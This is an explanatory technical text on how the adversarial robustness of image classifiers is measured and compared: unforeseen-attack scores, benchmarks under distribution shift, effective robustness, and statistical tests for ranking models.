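Suppose a model scores 80, 70, 45, 20, 5 and 0% against Elastic at the six strengths. Its accuracies sum to 220 and the specialists' sum to 402.3, so its UAR is 54.7. Testing at only the first two strengths would have given 89, so the range of strengths matters. The matching is imperfect, since specialists still reach 64.7% against the strongest Fog attack.

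Kang and colleagues average the UAR over six attacks that developers are asked not to train on: ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The table shows some of their adversarially trained networks, with training budgets on the 0 to 255 pixel scale:

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
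| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 16 and ℓ2, 4800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training gives some protection against attacks not used in training, since every robust network scores far higher than the ordinary one. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowered the held-out score by about 5. Testing only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed this decline. Training on two norms at once took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and brought almost no improvement.

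### What the later ImageNet-UA changed

Kang and colleagues called their test suite ImageNet-UA. The expanded version of their paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). The suite has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Eight core attacks determine the score, and developers may use the other eleven for tuning. The core attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch (which shifts colour channels in horizontal bands), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (blocky pixelation).

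The score, UA2, is the plain average accuracy over the eight core attacks, normally at the middle of three strengths, and no longer involves specialists. This makes it easier to compute and understand, but attacks that are hard for every model now lower all the scores.

Kaufmann and colleagues also had people classify the images. A majority vote of four raters gave the right class for 95.4% of unmodified images and about 91% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, with 80.2% correct and 16% marked as corrupted or ambiguous, so it may be fair to judge models less strictly on that attack.

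Some of the ImageNet results, in percent:

| Model | No attack | UA2 | JPEG | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 46.2 |
| Vision transformer, ℓ∞-trained | 76.8 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 56.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 54.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
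| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The best-performing model, DINOv2, learned from a very large set of unlabelled images and had no adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that unforeseen robustness is distinct from ℓp robustness and has partly improved through ordinary progress in computer vision.

However, DINOv2's lead may be due to weak attacks. Under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, its accuracy was 15.3% against PGD but 0.0% against two of AutoAttack's attacks. Switching from PGD to those attacks lowered the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The core attacks also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% could fall a long way under a stronger attack.

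Kaufmann and colleagues also recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training, citing ResNet-50 scores of 13.9% for ℓ2 and 10.0% for ℓ∞. That gap comes entirely from the JPEG attack, since over the other seven attacks the ℓ2-trained network averages 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.4%. The earlier UAR results still favour ℓ2 training, but this comparison adds little support.

Methods designed for several kinds of attack did better. On the 100-class subset, perceptual training reached a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for ℓ2 training. Adding a penalty on differences between the outputs for attacked versions of an image raised this to 29.5%. On CIFAR-10, a method that learns what noise to train with reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ℓ∞ training.

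### The competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues return to specialists but compare at each strength separately. If acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under an attack P of a given type and strength, and acc*(P) is the best achievable accuracy, the competitiveness ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

If a model has 30% accuracy against an attack and the best specialist has 60%, the model's ratio is 50. Nobody knows the true best accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimate it with the average accuracy of three specialists that use a small architecture, ResNet-18. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over all attacks, and another ranks them by their lowest ratio.

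Two made-up models show how the rankings can differ:

| Attack | Specialist | Model A | A's ratio | Model B | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 50% | 48% | 96 | 25% | 50 |
| ReColor | 75% | 45% | 60 | 36% | 48 |
| JPEG | 60% | 30% | 50 | 30% | 50 |
| Elastic | 50% | 1% | 2 | 25% | 50 |
| Average ratio | | | 52 | | 49.5 |
| Lowest ratio | | | 2 | | 48 |

A wins on the average even though an attacker with access to Elastic can defeat it almost every time.

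### Sixteen defended models

MultiRobustBench covers 16 defended CIFAR-10 models and nine attack types at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks per model. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, Elastic, ReColor, two JPEG attacks and LPIPS.

The best average ratio was 67.76, for a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. A network trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million generated images, scored 65.44. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, for a perceptually trained network. Because no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, some attack must have reduced that network's accuracy to at most 3.3%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10, which would put it at the top of the worst-case leaderboard. The order of the models on that leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of which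 is safer.

Spatial distortions were the hardest to withstand. The best average ratios were 38.48 against Elastic and 50.35 against StAdv, and none of the top three models overall achieved either.

Dai and colleagues then trained their own networks to see what helps. Adding a million generated images to perceptual training greatly raised the average ratio but barely changed the worst case. Results improved against the ℓp, JPEG and LPIPS attacks but worsened against StAdv and ReColor. Longer training also raised the average ratio but lowered the worst case, mainly because of the Elastic attack. Adding Elastic to the training attacks hardly changed this pattern.

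Smaller networks usually had higher ratios than larger ones, the reverse of what researchers often find for a single known attack. But Kaufmann and colleagues found that among ConvNeXt-V2 networks without adversarial training, larger ones had higher UA2 scores. Larger networks may therefore do worse only when they can overfit to a particular attack during training.

The average ratio covers both unforeseen attacks and kinds of attack the model trained on. The site lists the leading model as having seen only 8.84% of the test conditions, but this counts only strengths up to its training budgets. A third of the 180 attacks use the three norms it trained on. The site can also plot the ratio separately for attacks inside and outside the knowledge set, and the ratio for those outside better measures how well robustness carries over to unforeseen attacks.

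### The stability constant

Dai and colleagues also want a model's accuracy to change gradually between attacks of similar difficulty. They define the difficulty s(P) of an attack as the specialist's error rate, and the stability constant as

$$\mathrm{SC}(h)=\max_{P,\,Q}\;\left|\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,Q)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{s(Q)-s(P)}\right|.$$

Here P is an attack in the knowledge set (or no attack) and Q is any other test attack. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. A lower constant is better. If a model scores 70% on an attack it trained on and 50% on a new one, and the specialists' errors are 30% and 32%, this pair gives 20/2 = 10.

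One weakness of the formula is that it divides by a difference that can be tiny. If the second specialist's error were 30.1%, the same 20-point drop would give 200. The published constants run into the thousands, up to 5,823 for a perceptually trained network. Accuracy can't differ by more than 100 points, so with both quantities on the same scale, a constant of 5,823 requires two specialists whose errors are within 0.02 points of each other. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is usually many times larger than that. The constant therefore depends heavily on which attacks happen to be almost equally difficult.

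According to the benchmark's website, MultiRobustBench, stability constants should be compared only between models trained with the same threat model. The ranking looks more sensible within such groups. Among ℓ2-trained models, for instance, a method designed to improve stability had a constant of 905, compared with 1,110 for plain adversarial training.

### How much the specialists matter

UAR and the competitiveness ratio both depend on the accuracy of specialist networks as well as that of the model under test. If a better training recipe raises the specialist's accuracy from 60% to 75%, an unchanged model with 30% accuracy drops from a ratio of 50 to 40. If the specialist reaches only 25%, the same model scores 120. A poor specialist therefore inflates every model's score, while one with masked gradients lowers every score because its measured accuracy is too high. Scores are comparable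 only if they use the same specialists, and a report should give the raw accuracies beside them.

Dai and colleagues kept the version of each specialist with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which slightly raises the standard. They used the small architecture partly for speed, so a larger network can get a higher ratio through its size as well as its training.

The two scores also combine results across attack strengths differently. Suppose the specialists reach 80% against a weak version of an attack and 10% against a strong one, and a model scores 72% and 1%. UAR divides the model's total by the specialists' total, 73/90, which gives 81. The average competitiveness ratio takes the mean of the ratios at each strength, 90 and 10, which is 50. UAR gives most weight to weak attacks, where all accuracies are high. The competitiveness ratio counts every strength equally, so when a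 specialist's accuracy is close to zero, as with the strongest JPEG attack above, a difference of a fraction of a point in accuracy can change the ratio greatly.

Neither kind of average reveals a total failure on one attack, so readers need the separate scores for each attack. Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image, raised its mean UAR from 13.2 to 23.2, but its JPEG score stayed at 1.8. UA2 doesn't use the specialists but has the same problem, since ConvNeXt-V2's UA2 of 19.2% includes 0.0% on JPEG.

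### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out that researchers still have little basis for predicting which other attacks a defence will work against. Several later studies report tests on unseen attacks or distortions, but some of these tests are narrower than they sound.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies how design choices affect robustness to perturbations unseen in training, using 23 types of perturbation. Twelve are adversarial, but they are AutoAttack's four attacks run in three norms, so they cover only three threat models (sets of changes the attacker may make). The other eleven are common corruptions, such as blur and snow, which no attacker optimises. *Generalist++* (2025) also reports better resistance to unseen "attacks", but these are ordinary corruptions too.

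Other papers study detectors, which flag attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on two gradient-based attacks and detected four others with 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy. An existing detector did better on one of the four, with 94.5% against 93.5%. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports strong results across 16 pairings of training and test attacks drawn from four methods. These scores show that a detector can recognise the traces of an unfamiliar attack method. They don't measure the underlying classifier's robust accuracy, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid leaving those traces.

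OODRobustBench, which mainly concerns shifted data, also includes unseen threats, and Scionis and colleagues compared models across norms in 2026.

### When an attack stops being unforeseen

A held-out attack becomes part of the knowledge set once developers use scores on it to make decisions, even if no attacked image enters training. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and the score has a random error of one point. The highest-scoring version will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Repeated tuning also favours designs that suit the held-out attacks. This improves robustness to those attacks, but the gain may not extend to new ones. Croce and colleagues invited outside adaptive attacks to RobustBench partly to stop new defences from over-adapting to AutoAttack.

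The eleven tuning attacks in ImageNet-UA reduce this problem, but some resemble the core attacks closely. Whirlpool and Klotski both move pixels around, as Elastic does, and Fog simulates weather, as Snow does. A developer who tunes on Whirlpool has some advance knowledge of Elastic. A stricter test would hold out all the spatial attacks together, then all the weather attacks, and so on.

Public benchmarks have a further difficulty because anyone can download the attacks and see how earlier models scored. An evaluator can keep a few attack types private and use each only once, on a finished model. After publishing the result, the evaluator needs new attacks for the next model.

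## Testing robustness on shifted data

The tests described so far use images from the same source as the training data. A deployed model also receives images taken with other cameras, in other weather or at other hospitals. This difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift. Ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy on shifted data are easy to confuse. Ordinary accuracy is the share of shifted images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, while robust accuracy counts only those it still classifies correctly under attack. To measure robust accuracy in fog, for example, the tester first adds fog to the image, and the attacker may then change the foggy image by up to ε.

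Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured both. These are their results, in percent, for the CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy on the original test set:

| | Original test set | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.2 | 76.0 |
| ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 70.7 | 44.4 |

Robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. That share is 75.9% on the original test set and 58.4% on the shifted data. If it had stayed at 75.9%, robust accuracy on the shifted data would have been 57.7%. The drop in ordinary accuracy therefore explains only about half of the 26-point loss in robust accuracy, and a test without an attack would not have shown the rest.

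### The shifts in OODRobustBench

The benchmark has 23 data shifts. Eight are separate collections of images, four for each dataset:

| Kind of shift | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected test set | CIFAR10.1, CIFAR10.2 | ImageNet-V2 |
| Photographs from elsewhere | CINIC (shrunken ImageNet photographs) | ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) |
| Drawings and other artistic versions | CIFAR10-R | ImageNet-R |
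| Images that earlier networks got wrong | none | ImageNet-A |

The other 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities, which makes 4 + 75 = 79 shifted test sets in total. The overall score is the average of two means, one over the four collections and one over the corruptions. The drawings therefore count for an eighth of the score, nearly four times as much as any one type of corruption.

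Running AutoAttack on so many test sets would take too long, so Li, Wang and colleagues used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster. On the original test sets, accuracies measured with MM5 differed from those measured with AutoAttack by 0.16 points on average. The researchers also compared the two attacks on shifted data, using ten models, and the results differed by at most 0.4 points.

They also ran six unseen attacks on the original images. For networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, these were an ℓ∞ attack at 12/255, an ℓ2 attack at 0.5, and the PPGD, LPA, ReColor and StAdv attacks described in the previous section. With the unmodified test set, that makes 86 runs per model, or about 60,700 adversarial evaluations for 706 models.

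### Effective robustness

A model that is more robust on the original data will usually be more robust on shifted data too. To find out whether a model copes unusually well with the shift itself, researchers compare it with what other models of the same original robustness achieve. Taori and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020 for ordinary accuracy and called it effective robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues apply it to accuracy under attack:

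$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=R_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\text{orig}}(f)\big).$$

R_orig and R_shift are the robust accuracies of model f on original and shifted data, and β is a straight line fitted to many models.

In an invented example, four reference models have robust accuracies of 40, 50, 60 and 70% on the original data and 21, 31, 35 and 43% on the shifted data. The best-fitting line is

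$$\beta(R)=0.7R-6.$$

A new model P scores 50% on the original data and 35% on the shifted data. The line predicts 29%, so P's effective robustness is +6 points. Model Q scores 65% and 38%. The line predicts 39.5%, so Q's effective robustness is −1.5 points, but Q is still 3 points more robust than P on the shifted data. Effective robustness helps identify training methods that handle a shift well, but R_shift is the better measure for choosing a model to deploy.

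### Losses, lines and ceilings

Li, Wang and colleagues give the average loss of robust accuracy as 18% for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 31% for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks and 24% for ImageNet models. These are percentage points, not shares of the original robustness, and each averages the loss on shifted data with the loss under unseen attacks:

| Models | Loss, shifted data | Loss, unseen attacks | Average loss | Ceiling, shifted data | Ceiling, unseen attacks |
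|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 31 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 | 43% | 52% |

The 42-point loss for the ℓ2 models is probably due largely to the choice of attacks. One of the six attacks allows ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which can far exceed the ℓ2 budget used to train these models.

Some shifts are much worse than the average. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models lost 38 points on the drawings, 32 on images with altered contrast and 30 in fog.

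Li, Wang and colleagues also report that models that are more robust on the original data lose more robustness on shifted data, which they describe as diminishing returns. Their most robust CIFAR-10 model lost about 30 percentage points, and the least robust one in the same table lost about 18. But both models lost almost the same share of their original robustness, 43% and 42%, so the more robust model roughly kept its proportional advantage.

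Under many data shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted data is close to a linear function of robust accuracy on the original test set, R. For CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the published figures imply robust accuracy of about 0.71R − 5.3 on shifted data and 0.47R + 4.8 under unseen attacks. An increase of 10 points in R therefore corresponds to about 7 more points on shifted data and 5 more under unseen attacks. For ImageNet models tested on foggy images, it corresponds to only about 1 more point.

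The ceilings in the table are the values of such lines at R = 100%, so they estimate what existing methods would achieve if they became perfectly robust on the original data. The most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model reached only 70.7% and the most robust ImageNet model 59.8%, so the ceilings are extrapolated far beyond the data. They are better read as a way to express the slope of each line than as forecasts.

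The strength of the relation varies between unseen attacks. For CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, R² (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) was 0.98 for the larger ℓ∞ budget, 0.83 for ReColor and 0.74 for ℓ2, but 0.29 for PPGD, 0.10 for StAdv and 0.02 for LPA. Robustness to ℓ∞ changes is therefore almost no help in predicting which of these models will withstand LPA.

### Models far from the line

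Some networks failed suddenly under noise. One network trained with a method called HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Its rank fell from 22nd on the original data to 57th on the combined score for shifted data and unseen attacks. Three other networks trained with HAT did not fail this way, so the method may not be the cause. Networks trained with a data augmentation called AutoAugment failed consistently.

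The next table shows the results for plain PGD training and three methods that were above the line. Variation regularisation penalises differences between a network's outputs for attacked versions of the same image. Hypersphere embedding scales the network's internal features and weights to a fixed length. Adaptive smoothing combines an accurate network with a robust one. "Effective" is effective robustness in points, and the other figures are robust accuracies in percent.

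| Training | Original data | Shifted data | Effective, shifted data | Unseen attacks | Effective, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.5 | 32.1 | −0.9 | 27.9 | −1.9 |
| Variation regularisation | 49.9 | 31.8 | +1.5 | 34.7 | +6.6 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | 32.5 | −0.7 | 46.2 | +16.2 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5 | 43.3 | −1.0 | 46.7 | +9.4 |

The large gains were all against unseen attacks. On shifted data, no model in the comparisons of extra data, augmentation, architecture, size and training method was more than about 1.5 points above the line.

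The gains under unseen attacks need confirmation. Li, Wang and colleagues checked MM5 against AutoAttack, but for PPGD, LPA, StAdv and ReColor they relied on settings from earlier work. Some of the 16-point gain for hypersphere embedding could come from attacks getting stuck on this design.

### Robustness in unseen domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. They trained networks on several domains, meaning sets of images in different styles or from different places, and tested them on a domain left out of training. One dataset, PACS, consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Another, CAMELYON17, consists of tissue images for detecting tumours, with four hospitals for training and an unseen one for the test. The table shows accuracy in percent after adversarial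 training with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255:

| Dataset | No attack, training domains | No attack, unseen domain | AutoAttack, training domains | AutoAttack, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

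Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. Their study differs from that of Li, Wang and colleagues mostly in what it compares. They compare against an ordinarily trained network, which had less than 1% robust accuracy in every unseen domain, so 57% on PACS is a large improvement. Li, Wang and colleagues compare each model with its own score on the original data, and by that measure the PACS network lost 19 points. On four of the five datasets the loss was between 12 and 22 points, close to the losses in OODRobustBench.

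The studies also agree that greater robustness in the training domains leads to greater robustness in unseen domains. TRADES was more robust than PGD training in the training domains of all five datasets and in all five unseen domains. Robustness may have carried over more easily for Alhamoud and colleagues because they trained on several domains and used a small budget.

TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, is the clear exception. Of the images that the network classified correctly, 74% withstood the attack in the training domains and only 14% in the unseen one. The hospital result is arguably more worrying, because the loss of robustness was hard to see from ordinary accuracy, which fell by only 4 points in the new hospital while robust accuracy fell by 22.

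Visual difference between domains is a poor guide to such losses. Alhamoud and colleagues also certified smoothed classifiers on PACS against image scaling and translation. Photographs were the domain least like the others by a standard measure of visual similarity, yet the certified robustness carried over best to them.

### Adversarial training and ordinary accuracy

The results of Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy on unseen domains, despite the hope that it would help by making networks rely on sturdier features. On PACS, PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points in the training domains and 5.0 points in the unseen one. The drop was also larger in the unseen domain on OfficeHome, VLCS and TerraIncognita. On CAMELYON17, it was about 2 points in both the training and unseen domains.

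Adversarial training may still help on corrupted images. Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Kireev and colleagues in which it improved accuracy on them. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, include one adversarially trained and smoothed ResNet-50. It kept 65% of its ImageNet accuracy under artificial shifts such as noise and blur, compared with 47% for an ordinary ResNet-34. Under natural shifts such as sketches, it kept 39%, compared with 42% for the ResNet-34. But its ImageNet accuracy was only 44%, compared with 73% for the ResNet-34, so it was probably less accurate on both kinds of shifted data.

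### How the line depends on the models

Effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line. Dropping the weakest of the four invented reference models changes the line to 0.6R + 0.3. Model P's effective robustness then falls from 6 points to 4.7, and the ceiling falls from 64% to about 60%, although no model has changed.

This matters for OODRobustBench because Li, Wang and colleagues trained 519 of its 706 models themselves. These were usually weaker than the public models and came from a narrower range of training methods. The fits use 557 models, excluding those whose ordinary and robust accuracies add up to less than 110. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed more of the weak models, the fit became considerably worse for drawings, noise, fog and some other shifts. For CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models under unseen attacks, the public models and their own followed different lines, so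 a single line describes neither group well. Even so, OODRobustBench covers many more models and shifts than RobustBench's own analysis of such trends, which used 39 models and three shifts, according to the OODRobustBench project page.

Vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, can fall far from a line fitted to earlier kinds of model. In the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, a large version of OpenAI's CLIP had 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet and kept 94% of it under natural shifts. The ResNet-34 had a similar accuracy of 73.3% but kept only 42% of it. CLIP's effective accuracy would be very large relative to a line fitted to networks like the ResNet, but might be almost zero relative to one fitted to vision-language models. Under artificial shifts, CLIP kept 68% of its accuracy, and no model in the study kept 90%. Feuer and colleagues did not attack any of the models,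 so their results do not extend to robust accuracy.

### Severity

A shift also has a strength, and results at one strength may not predict the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits at ten levels, in equal steps. They trained networks on clean digits and the weakest noise, then measured ordinary accuracy at every level. The table shows two training methods for a ResNet-50, each represented by the three networks that did best at level 4:

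| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

The methods appear equally good at level 4, but two levels later they are 22 points apart. Averaging over severities can hide such a large drop in performance, so benchmark results averaged over five levels should also include the score for each level.

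Training on a severe shift does not always protect against milder ones. It did for noise on MNIST, but when Li, Hong and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and a very dark, noisy version of them, accuracy fell on milder versions and even on the clean images.

They also tested CLIP by training only a new output layer on top of it. On clean digits, it matched networks trained from scratch, but at the weakest noise level, the version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 was more than 40 points behind. The researchers suspect that such noise was rare in CLIP's training data. On rotated digits, which they consider a more common change, CLIP was only slightly worse than the other networks at mild angles and much better at steep ones. CLIP's good results under natural shifts therefore do not carry over to every new task, even when the shift is mild.

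## Ranking models by vulnerability

A difference in scores shows that one model is harder to fool than another only if it comes from the models rather than from unequal tests, and is larger than chance would produce. Even then, the ranking may hold for only one norm and one range of perturbation budgets.

### What has to be equal

Before anyone can rank two models, the tests need the same images, norm, budget, attack effort, preprocessing and input resolution.

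In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute a conflict between two 2021 studies to their different budgets. One study found transformers more robust to attack than convolutional networks, and the other found no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues compare their own 55 ImageNet models using whole robustness curves.

Attack effort affects rankings just as much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 general-purpose image encoders, each with a simple classifier trained on top. One vision transformer withstood a 10-step PGD attack on 60.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly, but a 200-step attack on only 8.4%. Another transformer lost just 2 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points when the attack ran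 longer, so a ranking based on 10 steps for every model would have put many pairs in the wrong order.

The longer attack took 41 hours of graphics-processor time instead of about 2, so Huang and colleagues looked for a way to choose which models to attack further. For each image, they measure how much more the 10-step attack lowers the model's margin than a one-step attack does, and divide this by the fall that the gradient at the original image predicts. If the gradient predicts a fall of 2, one step achieves 1.5 and ten steps achieve 3, this "drift" is (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75. A model's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later loss of robustness, while the correlation for the 10-step score was almost exactly zero. If there were time to attack only 11 encoders fully, choosing them by drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing by the 10-step score would find 5,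 about as many as choosing at random.

Attacking models with equal effort means setting the same limit on effort for each. The effort actually used can differ, because a good attack stops on an image once it succeeds. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used an average of 192 passes through a model with no ℓ∞ robustness and 6,691 through one with 67.8% ℓ∞ robustness.

Preprocessing can change the perturbation budget unnoticed. Many networks first subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division quadruples every change, so an attack that applies a limit of 8/255 after this step can change each pixel of the original image by at most 2/255.

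Resolution causes a similar problem on ImageNet, where models take images of different sizes, as Croce and colleagues note. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 spread evenly over a colour image changes each value by about 2/255 at 224 × 224 pixels, but by only 1.15/255 at 384 × 384. An ℓ∞ budget keeps the same limit per value, but the attacker has nearly three times as many values to change at the larger size. A report should therefore give each model's input size and state whether the attack changes the image before or after resizing.

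### Ordinary accuracy and training data

A model can have higher robust accuracy because it resists attacks better or because it makes fewer mistakes on unmodified images. Suppose one model classifies 90% of unmodified images correctly and withstands the attack on 60% of those, while another classifies 70% correctly and withstands the attack on 70% of those. The first has higher robust accuracy, 54% against 49%, although the second withstands the attack on a larger share of the images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy matters more for deployment than this share, which can also favour models that classify only the easy images correctly.

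*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares four agents that control simulated robots from images, using the same tasks, model size and training budget for each. It divides the area under each agent's performance curve by a fixed constant rather than by the agent's score without an attack, so an agent cannot rank highly just because it had little performance to lose.

Robust accuracy alone also doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinarily trained ones. The last column below includes only models whose exact architecture also has a published accuracy under ordinary training. Figures are averages, in percentage points for the last column and percent for the others.

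| Dataset and budget | Models | No attack | AutoAttack | Loss from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 (30 models) |

*VanillaBench* deliberately keeps the two accuracies separate. Merging them requires a guess about how often attacks occur. For example, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy and 50% robust accuracy would be right as often as one with 85% and 60% if half of all inputs were attacks. The first model would be right more often than the second if attacks were less common than that, and less often if they were more common.

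Extra training data gives what Croce and colleagues call a "clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy, so RobustBench marks the entries that use it. In *VanillaBench*, about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and a quarter of the CIFAR-100 models use extra data, compared with one of the 30 ImageNet models. The mark does not cover all additional images. The third-placed CIFAR-10 network in the 2021 snapshot of RobustBench trained on extra synthetic images, but RobustBench counted it as using no extra data. Its robust accuracy was 64.58%, two points below that of the leading network, which came from the same paper and did use extra data. The two networks also differ in depth, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the extra data.

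Someone choosing a model to deploy can ignore where its robustness came from, but anyone comparing training methods has to keep the data and architecture the same. They should also train several networks with each method, because two runs of the same method can give different scores.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A robust accuracy of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±3 points when measured on 1,000 images and about ±1 point when measured on 10,000. If two models score near 60% on separate samples of 1,000 images, the interval for their difference is about ±4.3 points, so a lead of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

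Testing both models on the same images gives a sharper comparison. Some images are hard for every model and others are easy for every model, and neither kind affects the difference. Take two invented models, X and Y, under the same attack on the same 1,000 images:

| | Y correct under attack | Y wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| X correct under attack | 560 | 60 |
| X wrong under attack | 30 | 350 |

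X has 62% robust accuracy and Y has 59%. X wins on 60 images and loses on 30, and they tie on the other 910. With b wins and c losses among n images, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

The paired comparison gives a difference of 3.0 points with a 95% interval of ±1.9, less than half as wide as the interval for separate samples. Under McNemar's test, the usual paired test for such tables, a fair coin would split the 90 disagreements at least as unevenly as 60 to 30 about once in 500 tries.

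*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies this test to ten models and corrects for the number of comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, so some will differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 45, giving 0.0011. X's lead, with a probability of about 0.002, would be significant if someone had planned to compare only these two models, but not if they were two of ten.

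*Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (2023) describes the Friedman test for comparing many methods on several datasets. The test ranks the methods within each combination of dataset, attack and strength, then checks whether some methods rank consistently higher. It assumes that the combinations are independent, but neighbouring strengths on one dataset are not, because they use the same images. The test can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

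A displayed ranking can also be much easier to change than a statistically clear one. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes a language model leaderboard where two targeted deletions of data changed which models were in the top 22. It took 19 deletions to bring in a model that was clearly ahead of the one it replaced.

None of these intervals allows for an attack that works better on one model than on the other.

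### Thirty defences under four norms

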